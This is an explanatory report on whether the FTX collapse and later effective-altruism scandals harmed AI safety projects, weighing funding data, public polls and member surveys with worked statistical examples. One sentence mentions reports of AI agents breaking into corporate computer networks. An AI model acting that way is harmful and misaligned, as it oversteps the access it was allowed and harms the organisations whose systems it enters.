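# Did scandals measurably harm funded AI safety projects? The evidence

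## The scandals, the projects and what would count as measured harm

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how their money and careers can do the most good. It was a main early source of funds and recruits for artificial intelligence (AI) safety work. In November 2022 FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, EA's best-known donor, collapsed in a fraud, and further scandals followed. Insiders and critics have said ever since that AI safety projects suffered because of their links with EA. That claim is narrower than the claim that EA itself lost standing, and it is harder to test because most of the data concern EA.

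### Effective altruism and AI safety

An AFP explainer that The Standard carried in autumn 2026 traces the ideas of effective altruism (EA) to the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least a tenth of their income. EA has no leader or membership roll, but the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences, courses and an online forum. According to TIME, over 6,000 people attended the EA Global conferences of 2022, and the movement had at least 371 local groups.

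The movement took up AI through its interest in catastrophes. Many members are longtermists, who believe the interests of people not yet born should weigh heavily in today's choices. That makes preventing human extinction very important to them. The movement also shared many members with the rationalists, a neighbouring online community that had formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. AI safety is still only one EA cause among several. CEA's head, Zachary Robinson, pointed out in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI. So a figure for EA as a whole combines AI safety with causes such as bed nets and hen welfare.

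The AI safety projects in this report are training programmes, research groups, venues and grantmakers that depend on grants. For years, a handful of donors close to EA paid for most of them. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. A post on its grantmaking, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, mentions hundreds of AI grants since 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, pays for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of CEA, makes small grants to individuals and new groups.

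This concentration has persisted. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied $63.6 million of the $111.2 million that funders spent on AI safety in 2024. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) attributes $400 million of roughly $550 million for 2025 to Coefficient Giving, though many of its figures are best guesses and some of the money is counted twice. Coefficient Giving has described its share of the field's philanthropy as concentrated and encouraged its grantees to find other donors.

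### FTX and its Future Fund

Bankman-Fried had taken up the EA idea of "earning to give", which means making as much money as possible in order to give it away. He founded FTX and a trading firm, Alameda Research, and in February 2022 his foundation opened the FTX Future Fund. According to the fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Its areas of interest included the safe development of AI. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money, and three colleagues made major contributions. MacAskill sat on the fund's team. One early grant, a fair example of the projects in question, provided up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer programme in machine-learning safety for up to 100 students.

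The fund's open call also incidentally tested how far the field depended on EA for people. The fund advertised the call widely, hoping that technology founders from outside would propose new projects, and received more than 1,700 applications. In its June update, FTX Future Fund (2022) reported disappointment with the response from outside founders. Most of the applications that interested the staff came from people who already worked in the fund's areas or belonged to the EA community. The staff were insiders too and may have found insiders' proposals more appealing, so this is weak evidence about who applied but better evidence about who got funded.

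Customers tried to withdraw $6 billion from FTX in 72 hours, according to DW's *Crypto exchange giant FTX collapses, CEO resigns*, and Bankman-Fried could not raise the money to pay them. Derschowitz (2026) recounts in *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?* that billions of dollars of customers' money had secretly gone to Alameda. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, less than nine months after the fund launched. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants.

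### The scandals, by date

- 11 November 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried resigned as its chief executive, as reported by Morris (2022), in *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*. A jury later convicted him of fraud, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.
- 9 January 2023. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, an early voice on AI risk whose Oxford institute closed in 2024, repudiated a racist email he had sent 26 years before. Bostrom, in *Apology for an Old Email*, later added the outcome of Oxford's investigation, which found that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere; the Centre for Effective Altruism had condemned his words within days.
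- February and March 2023. Seven women told TIME of misconduct in EA circles that ranged from harassment to sexual assault, and a board member of CEA's parent charity resigned after the article came out, as EV UK (2023) announced. Bloomberg followed in March with further allegations, one of them against an AI researcher, which the forum post *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg News* (2023) relayed to the movement.
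- 7 September 2023. Pace (2023), in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, accused the founders of Nonlinear, a small AI safety organisation, of mistreating former employees. Nonlinear said it disputed 85 of the claims.
- 27 February 2026. A former CEA employee described, in *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, how a colleague had harassed her and how senior staff had failed to act for about nine months. An external investigator found that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.
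- 11 September 2026. Manifund, a funding platform for AI safety and EA projects, announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda, who had served a prison term for her part in the fraud, as reported in The Block's *Former Alameda CEO Caroline Ellison joins nonprofit charity Manifund* (2026). CEA responded by refusing Manifund a platform at its events, according to Protos' *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*.

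These events differ in size, and also in whose conduct was at fault. No AI safety project committed the FTX fraud. Nonlinear, by contrast, is an AI safety organisation, with nearly $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $250,000 from the Future Fund behind it, according to the EA Forum. If donors dropped Nonlinear after September 2023, they did so over accusations against Nonlinear. That would be a consequence of the scandal, but it would tell us nothing about damage by association; for that one would have to look at other AI safety groups. Manifund is a similar case, since it chose whom to hire. (The Nonlinear accusations also need some discounting. Pace warned readers that much of the material came from a deliberate search for negative information.)

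The list omits the Trump administration's later attacks on EA over AI policy because they didn't depend on any wrongdoing. The attacks began in autumn 2026 with a Defense Department post that set "Americanism" against EA, according to The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*. An Economist leader, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, took them as a sign of the movement's influence. The attacks may reduce or increase support for AI safety projects, and any poll or application count from late 2026 will include their effect.

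### How a scandal reaches a project

A scandal can harm a project most directly by reducing its funds. A training programme waiting for a Future Fund grant in November 2022 had a budget gap regardless of its reputation, as did any project that later had to return money to FTX's bankrupt estate (a clawback). Donors, universities, job candidates or officials may also avoid a project because they don't want to be associated with it, and its own staff may lose heart and leave. Only the loss of support through association is reputational spillover, meaning support a project loses because of someone else's wrongdoing.

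These routes are hard to separate in a real organisation. A research group might lose a grant from FTX, fail to replace it because other donors have turned cautious, and then lose its best researcher, who is tired of the uncertainty and of defending the movement. If the group then closes, all three routes will have contributed, but the public record will show only the closure.

People disagreed about spillover from the start. In *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?*, published a week after the bankruptcy, Cheney (2022) separated the direct loss of grants from indirect damage to the movement, and found experts split on the second. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, thought the crash might curb EA's growth, with wider effects on giving. Charlie Bresler, co-founder of a charity that promotes giving to the poor, expected short-term damage to the EA brand but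 no lasting harm to the causes. The most useful argument came from Tim Ogden, GiveWell's board chair, who did not believe that donors would go from "FTX was a fraud" to giving up on bed nets. He worried more about pandemic preparedness, because FTX was associated with longtermism and longtermism with pandemic work. By the same reasoning, AI safety was more exposed than bed nets, since the public also associates it with longtermism. Ogden's argument suggests where to look for harm, but he had no figures when he made it.

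Dependence on EA could also have made a project either more or less vulnerable to the scandals. A project that draws its applicants and small donors from one community suffers if that community shrinks or becomes ashamed of itself. But public opinion has little effect on a project funded by a large grant from a foundation already committed to AI safety, as long as the foundation keeps funding it. The Long-Term Future Fund had both kinds of support. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, about half of its money in 2022 came from direct donations and about 40 per cent from Open Philanthropy.

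### Three tests

This report counts a scandal as having measurably harmed a project if there is evidence that something the project depends on, such as applications, income, staff or partners, fell below what it would have been without the scandal. A poll showing that people think less of EA does not qualify, however well conducted, because the respondents may never have had anything to offer an AI safety project.

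A budget that went unfilled after November 2022 could reflect the loss of FTX money, a donor's private losses or a change in a foundation's priorities, rather than damage to reputation. It would be evidence that reputation mattered if a partner gave it as the reason, or if projects that carried the EA name lost more than similar projects that did not.

How long a drop lasted matters, because a bad decade affects a small charity differently from a bad winter. In November 2026, Khaleej Times quoted Robinson as saying that EA was "on an up right now" after several difficult years. He was speaking about the movement, and as its best-placed advocate, but his remark is a reason to check the duration of every drop.

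Harm is hard to measure mostly because nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the scandal. An invented example shows the usual ways of estimating it and how they go wrong. Suppose an AI safety course received 1,000 applications in the year before a scandal and 1,200 in the year after. A before-and-after comparison would find no harm, because applications rose by 200. Now suppose that a similar machine learning course, with no ties to the movement, went from 1,000 applications to 1,500 over the same period. This course can serve as a comparison group because the scandal did not affect it, so its growth suggests how the safety course would otherwise have grown. By this estimate, the safety course would have received 1,500 applications without the scandal, so the scandal reduced applications by 300, or a fifth.

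The figure of 300 assumes that interest in AI safety would otherwise have grown as fast as interest in machine learning, so that applications to the two courses would have risen at the same rate. If interest in AI safety was growing faster and would have doubled applications to 2,000, the loss was 800. If it was growing by only a fifth, there was no loss.

Surveys can also mislead through selective dropout, which happens when the people who lost trust stop answering. The more people a scandal drives away, the more of its effect the survey misses. Say the same course asks 100 former students each year how much they trust it, on a scale from 0 to 10, and before the scandal they all answer 8. Afterwards, 80 of them still think 8 and the other 20 have gone down to 3, so the true average is 7. If those 20 have also unsubscribed from the mailing list, the questionnaire reaches only the other 80,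 and the measured average is still 8.

### Nineteen days

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so any data series that starts or breaks in that month mixes the effects of both events. Those effects on AI safety were probably opposite, since FTX's collapse gave people a reason to avoid projects with EA money, while ChatGPT gave many people their first reason to care about the subject. New funders soon arrived. The UK government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, and that December OpenAI offered $10 million in safety research grants. A project could have lost its FTX grant and several embarrassed donors and still have been larger at the end of 2023 than at the start.

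Annual figures cannot separate the effect of FTX's collapse from that of ChatGPT's release, and monthly figures barely can. A comparison group could separate them if ChatGPT had boosted it by the same amount and FTX had not affected it, but such groups are scarce. The organisations most likely to have had the same boost were other AI safety organisations, and most of the established ones had also taken money from EA donors. The remaining options are to compare projects that openly identified with EA with those that did not, or to ask the people who stayed away why they did.

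## Polls of the public and of students

Few Americans had heard of EA when FTX collapsed, and few have since. A national poll on the movement's reputation therefore reflects the opinions of only one or two respondents in a hundred, and the result depends heavily on how the pollster identifies them. Most of the polling comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement. It first asked a large sample of Americans about EA in spring 2022, about six months before the bankruptcy, so later polls have a baseline.

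### How many people know what EA is

People sometimes claim in surveys to have heard of things they haven't. Rethink Priorities' report on its 2022 poll, *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, attributes this mostly to respondents not wanting to seem ignorant. They rarely lie outright, but they lean towards yes when a phrase sounds familiar, and both words in "effective altruism" are familiar. Rethink Priorities later added an invented term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", to its list, and 8 per cent of US adults said they had heard of it, compared with 5 per cent for longtermism, a real term.

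Rethink Priorities also tests whether respondents who have heard of EA know what it is. Respondents tick the terms they have heard of, and those who tick EA and think they have a basic understanding of it explain it in their own words. The researchers grade these explanations and discard any copied from the internet. An explanation passes the strict test if it clearly refers to a core idea of the movement, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to someone associated with it, or if it mentions a scandal. Vaguer explanations pass only a loose test.

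| Fieldwork | Pollster | Sample | Said they had heard of EA | Passed the loose test | Passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Rethink Priorities | 6,130 US adults | 19% | – | 2.6% |
| 2023 | YouGov | 1,000 Americans | 22% | no test | no test |
| October 2023 | Rethink Priorities | US adults | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024 | Rethink Priorities | 4,890 US adults | 12% | 2% | under 1% |
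| February–April 2025 | Rethink Priorities | about 5,600 US adults | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% or less |

About a year after FTX collapsed, YouGov reported that 22 per cent of 1,000 Americans were familiar with EA, and that 81 per cent of those familiar with it approved of it. Rethink Priorities replied in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* (2023) that the familiarity figure was exceptionally unlikely to be true. If Rethink Priorities' tests are right, only 10 to 30 of the 220 people who said they were familiar with EA knew what it was. About 178 of the 220 approved. The approval rate could have been 81 per cent even if 30 people knew what EA was and all of them disapproved, because the other 190 were mostly approving of the words "effective altruism".

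Rethink Priorities ran several surveys after November 2022 to see whether FTX had made EA better known. It found no dramatic rise in awareness, but noted that small changes are hard to detect when so few people know the term. FTX itself became much better known. In 2025, 16 per cent of US adults said they had heard of the exchange, so even allowing for some overclaiming, several Americans knew of FTX for each one who could explain EA. Most people who followed the fraud had no existing opinion of EA that it could damage.

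### Opinion of EA before and after FTX

*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (West, 2023) collects the evidence available seven months after the collapse. Rethink Priorities polled the US public before and after the collapse, and polled more educated and better-informed Americans in February and March 2023. About 99 per cent of the people who knew of EA did not mention FTX. Attitudes among those who knew of EA stayed positive and may have improved. However, people who also knew of FTX rated EA lower, by 1.5 standard deviations.

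That gap is very large. If the answers in both groups followed a bell curve, the average person who knew of both EA and FTX would rate EA lower than about 93 per cent of people who knew of EA but not FTX. West attached "large uncertainty" to the estimate, so its exact size is unreliable. The polls showed only that few people were highly familiar with both EA and FTX, and West warned that they did not rule out that those few had come to think worse of EA.

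The 99 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on who counts as knowing EA. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities began Pulse, a repeated national survey, and nine of the 4,890 respondents brought up FTX when they explained what EA was. About 12 per cent of adults claimed to have heard of EA, which in a sample of that size is roughly 590 people, and nine out of 590 is 1.5 per cent. But only 39 respondents passed the strict test, and nine out of 39 is 23 per cent. West does not give the threshold behind his figure. If he counted everyone who claimed to know EA, a sizeable minority of those who really knew it may have had FTX in mind even then. (The 23 per cent errs in the other direction, since mentioning FTX was one way to pass the test.)

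According to *Pulse 2024*, 51 per cent of the people who passed the strict test felt positive about EA and 38 per cent felt negative. When the researchers also counted those who passed the loose test, the figures were 70 and 22 per cent. The strict group had 39 people, so about 15 felt negative, and more than half of those were the nine who cited FTX, all of whom disliked EA. Without the nine, the negative share would have been nearer 20 per cent. The difference measures the harm done by FTX only if the nine had once thought well of EA, or would have done without the scandal. Rethink Priorities suggested that some people may have come across EA only through the scandal. Such people would think badly of EA, but the movement would not have lost their support, and no AI safety project would have lost them as applicants.

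In early 2025, people who had heard of FTX still rated EA lower than people who had not, according to the second wave of Pulse, which Jamie Elsey reported on the Centre for Effective Altruism's forum. Among respondents who passed the strict test, those who had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, and those who had not gave it 5.6. If FTX made no difference to ratings, a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than one survey in a hundred (p = .008). The looser test gave almost the same result, 4.5 against 5.5. Between 65 and 70 per cent of those who knew EA still felt positive about it, with no reliable change since 2024. Awareness of FTX had fallen by three percentage points in about half a year.

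Hearing about FTX may not explain the whole gap. People who can identify both FTX and EA probably follow technology and finance news closely, and may have viewed EA less favourably to begin with. People who already disliked EA also had more reason to remember its link with a fraud. To separate these explanations, a pollster would have to question the same people before and after they learned of the scandal. FTX probably caused part of the gap, given that all nine people who volunteered the connection in 2024 were negative, but the polls do not show how much.

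Pulse also gives a reason for caution about before-and-after comparisons. At the end of the survey, respondents who had not heard of EA read a short description of it as a philosophy and community that uses evidence to find the best ways of doing good, and whose main causes are global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as artificial intelligence. In 2025, 57 per cent responded positively, 36 per cent were neutral and 7 per cent responded negatively. Responses were slightly but detectably less positive than the year before. The positive share fell from 73 to 67 per cent among Democrats and from 59 to 50 per cent among Republicans.

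These people had never heard of EA, so they can hardly have held FTX against it. Between the two waves there was a presidential election, a change of government and deep cuts to foreign aid, any of which could have made people less receptive to a description that mentions charities for the global poor. If a scandal had broken in those months, the whole fall would have looked like its effect in a before-and-after comparison.

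### Students and the people who run student groups

Students matter more to AI safety projects than the average adult does because training programmes recruit them. They also know more about EA. Between November 2022 and February 2023, while FTX was still in the news, Rethink Priorities asked students on university campuses what they thought effective altruism meant, and where and when they had first heard of it. Of the 233 students who had come across EA, 13 (5.6 per cent) referred to FTX or Bankman-Fried, directly or indirectly.

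West first reported that 18 of the 233 students who had encountered EA mentioned FTX. A commenter pointed out that this was 7.7 per cent, which did not seem so small. West then found that five of the 18 had not encountered EA, and he corrected the count to 13. The corrected post still describes the 13 as 1.1 per cent of all respondents, a percentage that fits the old count of 18. Together, that percentage and the old count imply a total of about 1,600 students, of whom about 14 per cent had encountered EA. With only 233 people in the relevant group, the true share who would mention FTX could plausibly be anywhere between 3 and 9 per cent.

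The same commenter's more serious objection, which also applies to the national polls, was that neither question was likely to pick up most of the people whose opinion of EA had fallen. A student who heard of EA from a friend in 2021 and lost respect for it in 2022 would truthfully answer "from a friend, in 2021". The commenter proposed a much better question, which was whether people had any concerns or negative opinions about EA and, if so, what they were. The 5.6 per cent measures how many students thought of FTX first when someone said "effective altruism", so it is best treated as a lower bound on the share who connected FTX with EA.

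Even so, a rate of 5.6 per cent helps to explain why people who recruited for EA groups came away with a gloomier impression than the pollsters did. West remarked that with an incidence in the single digits, most organisers would meet at least one person who raised FTX. If each student who knows EA has a 5.6 per cent chance of bringing up FTX, an organiser who talks to 20 of them has a 68 per cent chance of hearing about it at least once, and one who talks to 40 has a 90 per cent chance.

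In May 2023, CEA asked some university group organisers how worried they were about how their group was perceived on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX. Both said they had seen no impact from it, though one thought this might change when the new academic year began in the autumn.

The score of 3.8 out of 10 is hard to interpret because nobody had asked the question before FTX, so worry may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Organisers had other worries, and West guessed that people reacted badly to EA's perceived ties to the technology industry, or to earning to give, more often than to FTX. The poll is also open to selective dropout, since organisers who quit out of embarrassment in January were no longer running groups in May. The comments on FTX are more informative than the score because organisers can see how many people sign up. If FTX had sharply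 reduced attendance, more than two of them would probably have mentioned it.

### What an unchanged average means

The argument that FTX did little harm relies heavily on the finding that opinion of EA held steady among people who knew of it. That average would barely change even if the few people who connect EA with FTX came to think much less of it. Taking West's figures at face value, if 1 per cent of the people who know EA connect it with FTX, and their opinion falls by 1.5 standard deviations, the average falls by 0.01 × 1.5, or 0.015 standard deviations.

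A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each of two survey waves to detect a change of size d. It is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real change. For d = 0.015 the answer is about 70,000 people per wave. All of them must know EA, because nobody else has an opinion to change. If 2 per cent of adults qualify, the pollster has to interview 3.5 million Americans before the scandal and another 3.5 million after it. If 1 per cent qualify, each wave needs 7 million. Pulse interviews about 5,000.

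One per cent is probably too low, since people can make the connection without volunteering it. If 10 per cent of those who know EA had made the connection, the average would have fallen by 0.15 standard deviations. To detect that fall, a pollster would need about 700 people who know EA in each wave, which still means interviewing 35,000 to 70,000 adults each time.

The formula also gives the smallest fall that a poll of realistic size could reliably detect. In the 2022 poll, 2.6 per cent of the 6,130 respondents, about 160 people, passed the strict test. With 160 such people in each of two waves, the smallest detectable fall is about 0.3 standard deviations. A fall of that size would result if one in five of the people who knew EA lowered their opinion by 1.5 standard deviations. With 39 people per wave, as in the first wave of Pulse, the smallest detectable fall is about 0.6, equivalent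 to two in five lowering their opinion by 1.5.

The steady average in Rethink Priorities' polls rules out the possibility that most people who knew of EA turned sharply against it after FTX. But a fifth of them could have done so without the change showing clearly in polls of this size.

The average can also move without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people know of EA and rate it 5.5 on average. If ten more then hear of it because of a fraud and rate it 2, the average drops to about 5.2, even though the original 100 haven't changed their views. Good publicity in the same months would have the opposite effect, and newcomers who liked EA could offset lower ratings from people who used to admire it. This may be why attitudes looked slightly better after FTX than before, though sampling error would explain it just as well.

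The effect on an AI safety project depends on who changed their mind, which a national average does not show. The United States has about 260 million adults. If 1 per cent of them know EA and 1 per cent of those connect it with FTX, that is 26,000 people, more than four times the number who attended the EA Global conferences of 2022. If they are scattered among people who read the business pages, there will be no noticeable effect on training programmes. There will be one if they include a good share of the few thousand people who might apply for an AI safety fellowship, referee a grant or offer a research group a desk at a university.

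### Opinion in autumn 2026

The second wave of Pulse predates the White House's attacks on EA by more than a year, so its awareness figures may already be out of date. In an AFP report that Khaleej Times carried in November 2026, CEA's head, Robinson, said that "people are curious to learn about us now". If he is right, more Americans have an opinion of EA than at any time since Rethink Priorities began polling on it, and many formed that opinion from the administration's criticism or from replies to it.

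Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, wrote that EA "enjoys majority support" among people familiar with its tenets. He linked to an article in The Economist but gave no percentage, sample or question wording. The claim is consistent with the 65 to 70 per cent that Pulse recorded in 2025, but also with a substantial fall from that level. A majority proves little if the poll relied on respondents' own reports of what they knew, as YouGov's did in 2023.

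There is better evidence on what the public thinks of AI safety itself. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62 per cent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, in a survey that ended in early October 2026. The share was about the same in August 2025. Some 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans supported stricter government regulation. Unless awareness of EA has grown many times over, nearly all of these voters formed their views without knowing what EA is. Public concern about AI therefore seems to depend very little on EA's reputation.

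The steady 62 per cent makes it hard to believe that FTX or later scandals discredited the whole idea of AI risk with the American public. The attacks may still have had some effect, because reports of AI agents breaking into corporate computer networks were alarming people over the same period and could have cancelled it out. The figure also doesn't show whether funders changed their minds, since voters don't review grant applications.

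### Researchers, technology workers and officials

Machine-learning researchers, people in the technology industry and government officials can help or harm an AI safety project far more than the public can, and they are much more likely to have heard of both EA and FTX. When West published his compilation, a reader asked whether anyone had studied such groups, and suggested that people who know EA without belonging to it might think worse of it than its members or the general public do. West knew of no plans for such a study but thought one would be useful, in part because he had heard competing theories about how AI safety projects should present themselves to AI researchers and wanted data to decide between them.

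West had only hearsay about officials, which was that people working in policy were unusually "spooked" by FTX. He found this plausible, although he guessed that EA members in policy overestimated how much outsiders cared about the movement's troubles. Both could be true. A few nervous officials would not show up in any national sample, but they could matter a great deal to a small organisation that needs meetings with them.

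The early 2023 poll of educated and informed Americans and the campus survey come closest to covering the people AI safety projects most want to reach. In the second wave of Pulse, graduates of a select group of top universities were more likely to know of EA than other graduates. These results suggest that awareness is concentrated among the people these projects want to reach, and that a national average therefore understates their exposure to the scandal. The results don't show what those people concluded from it.

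Sample size is barely a problem for groups like these. Suppose half of all machine-learning researchers connected EA with FTX, and their opinion of EA fell by 0.6 standard deviations. The average opinion among all researchers would then have fallen by 0.3 standard deviations, and polling 175 researchers before the collapse and 175 after it would have been enough to detect the change. Pollsters can no longer do the earlier poll, but they can still run an experiment.

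In the simplest version, researchers would read the same description of an AI safety fellowship and say whether they would apply, recommend it to a student or agree to supervise a project. A random half would also read that donors from the EA movement pay for it. Both halves would have lived through the same news about ChatGPT, FTX and the White House, so random assignment means any difference in their answers would come from the extra sentence. To detect a drop in support from 50 to 45 per cent, the experiment would need about 1,570 people in each half, which is easy to arrange with the general public but expensive with researchers. With 200 in each half, it could reliably detect only a drop of 14 points or more.

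None of the polls above varied the label in this way. Such an experiment would also pick up dislike of EA that predates November 2022, so it would need a third version of the description that mentioned FTX to separate the effect of the scandal from that of the movement's older reputation for being strange. Respondents' stated willingness to apply might not match what they would do. Even with those limits, the result would bear directly on AI safety projects, unlike further polls on whether Americans have heard of effective altruism.

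## Surveys of people inside effective altruism

Surveys of effective altruists avoid the main weakness of the public polls, because members of the movement knew what FTX was. Many of the applicants, staff and small donors of AI safety projects also come from the movement. The movement's main survey began in 2014, according to the forum's page on the *Effective Altruism Survey*, and Rethink Priorities now runs it. The 2022 wave happened to open on 31 October, 11 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy, so some members rated the community before the collapse and others after it.

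### The December 2022 survey

On 2 December, CEA and Rethink Priorities added questions about FTX to the main survey. *Announcing FTX Community Response Survey* (2022) invited members who had not yet taken the main survey to do so, and gave everyone else a separate link to the new questions. By 1 January 2023, 1,312 people had answered the FTX questions, 1,012 in the main survey and 300 through the link. The main survey had 3,567 respondents. About 80 per cent of those offered the FTX questions agreed to answer them, compared with 83 per cent for a different set of optional questions before the collapse, so the subject seems to have put few people off.

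Because of FTX, 58 per cent of respondents had concerns about EA's central organisations and 48 per cent about those organisations' leaders, but only 25 per cent had new concerns about EA's principles. Some 31 per cent had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders other than FTX and Alameda staff, and 38 per cent were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public. Even so, 47 per cent thought the community had responded well so far, and 21 per cent thought it had not.

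One respondent complained that some of the statements were too strong, such as wanting the community to "look very different", with which 39 per cent agreed and 42 per cent disagreed. People who wanted moderate change may have had to disagree. The statement about being "less likely" to associate with EA was too broad, since it covers both resigning from a student group and leaving a line off a CV.

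### A small fall or a large one

Rethink Priorities estimated the fall in satisfaction in two ways. In the FTX questions, respondents rated their current satisfaction with the community from 1 to 10 and recalled what it had been at the start of November. Current ratings averaged 0.54 points lower than recalled ones, and the median was 7 rather than 8. Rethink Priorities also plotted ratings in the main survey by response date, which doesn't rely on memory, and found that satisfaction fell after the collapse. Later ratings would probably have been lower anyway, because the most engaged members tend to answer early and to be more satisfied, but satisfaction fell among both less and more engaged members.

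Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* described the fall in satisfaction as "significant, but small". West, in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, put it at 0.5 to 1 point and concluded that sentiment had not changed very much overall. A reader called it a big drop. In the reader's experience, averages on satisfaction scales like this one are always between about 7 and 9.5, because people who would answer 3 have already left. A fall of 0.5 to 1 point would be 20% to 40% of that range.

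Another reply gave the changes in satisfaction for the 951 people who had ratings for both before and after. Satisfaction fell for 43 per cent of them, stayed the same for 53 per cent and rose for 4 per cent. Among those whose ratings fell, 67 per cent dropped by one point, 22 per cent by two and 11 per cent by three or more. The average drop in this group was therefore about 1.5 points, but the overall average fell by much less because most people's ratings didn't fall.

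The same reply turned these shares into a standardised difference. It counted everyone whose rating fell and half of those whose rating stayed the same:

42.7% + ½ × 53.2% = 69.3%

That is roughly the share of people who would say they had been more satisfied before, if they had to choose. The figure of 0.7 comes from comparing two bell curves. When their averages are 0.7 standard deviations apart, a random draw from the higher curve exceeds one from the lower curve that same percentage of the time. But individual members' ratings in the 2022 survey had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a difference of 0.54 points is only about 0.3 standard deviations.

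The two results differ because the first compares each member's rating with their own earlier one, while the second compares the fall with the differences between members. Members already differed a lot in how satisfied they were, so a randomly chosen member's rating from before would be higher than a different member's rating from after only about 59 per cent of the time. The fall was small compared with the spread of opinion in the movement, but more than four in ten members noticed a fall in their own satisfaction, and almost none noticed a rise.

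For an AI safety project, the size of each person's drop is more useful than either label. About 270 of the 951 people dropped by one point, and someone who goes from 8 to 7 will probably still apply for a fellowship. The about 45 people (5 per cent) who dropped by three points or more are the most likely to have withdrawn their help.

Reliance on memory weakens this evidence. The reply doesn't give the source of the "before" ratings, but at most 300 of the people who answered the FTX questions had taken the main survey earlier. At least 650 of the 951 must therefore have been recalling how they felt before the scandal, and people who are angry with a community may misremember how much they used to like it. At the end of 2023, Rethink Priorities asked members to recall how satisfied they had been shortly after the collapse. Members who could be matched to their 2022 answers recalled an average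 of 6.9, but they had given 7.4 at the time. The difference is about as big as the fall that the recalled ratings showed in 2022, though Rethink Priorities thought these members might have been remembering a later and lower point, when more of the story was out. The ratings by date are better evidence that satisfaction fell, and the recalled ratings are a rough guide to how far.

### Satisfaction since 2022

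The follow-up ran from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024, and Rethink Priorities published it in March 2024. Participants came through emails to earlier respondents who had agreed to be contacted, and through a forum post, *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment*. Only 398 people took part, so no more than a quarter of the roughly 1,600 people Rethink Priorities had permission to email can have answered. The forum post also advertised a survey on sexual harassment, and respondents who came through channels other than email were less satisfied on average.

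The next full survey opened in December 2024 and had 2,078 respondents. Rethink Priorities published its results during 2025, and the *Effective Altruism Survey* page lists no results from later surveys. No survey of members therefore covers the scandals of 2026.

| Respondents | Average satisfaction (1–10) |
|---|---|
| 2020 survey | 7.26 |
| 2022 survey, everyone | 7.16 |
| 2022 survey, after 7 November | 6.99 |
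| Follow-up, December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| 2024 survey | 7.11 |

A year after the bankruptcy, satisfaction was either still falling or had fallen further and begun to recover. In 2023, a reader commenting on West's compilation guessed that the effect would be negligible within two years. The 2024 average supports that guess, since it is not reliably different from the 2020 average.

But the mix of respondents had changed. Members who joined in 2024 rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.55 on average, compared with 6.25 for those who joined before 2010. Newcomers had been more satisfied than veterans before FTX too, so a steady supply of them can raise the average while veterans stay unhappy. The 2024 survey also had about 40 per cent fewer respondents than the 2022 survey. Rethink Priorities could track roughly 3,200 of the 2022 respondents through their forum accounts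 or email addresses, and its counts imply that about 77 per cent of them were missing from the 2024 data. Many of them will have skipped the survey or used a new address. Still, we can learn little from the recovery in the average about the members FTX upset most, because they had the most reason to drop out.

A reader of the 2023 follow-up inferred that the least satisfied people had stopped answering. Ratings of 3 to 5 were more common than in late 2022, but ratings of 1 and 2 were not, although spreading dissatisfaction would be expected to increase both. Rethink Priorities replied that so few people ever gave the lowest ratings that a sample of 398 couldn't settle the question. Both points are fair. The bias could also run the other way, if angry members answer in order to complain, but that seems less likely a year after the event, when they could just as easily have left.

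Trust in Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and CEA also declined slightly between December 2022 and a year later, while trust in the careers charity 80,000 Hours showed no reliable change. Large majorities trusted all three in December 2022, Open Philanthropy most and CEA least, and most respondents still trusted them a year later. Trust in CEA was then about 0.8 standard deviations below trust in Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, which matters most to AI safety projects, does not depend on members for its money.

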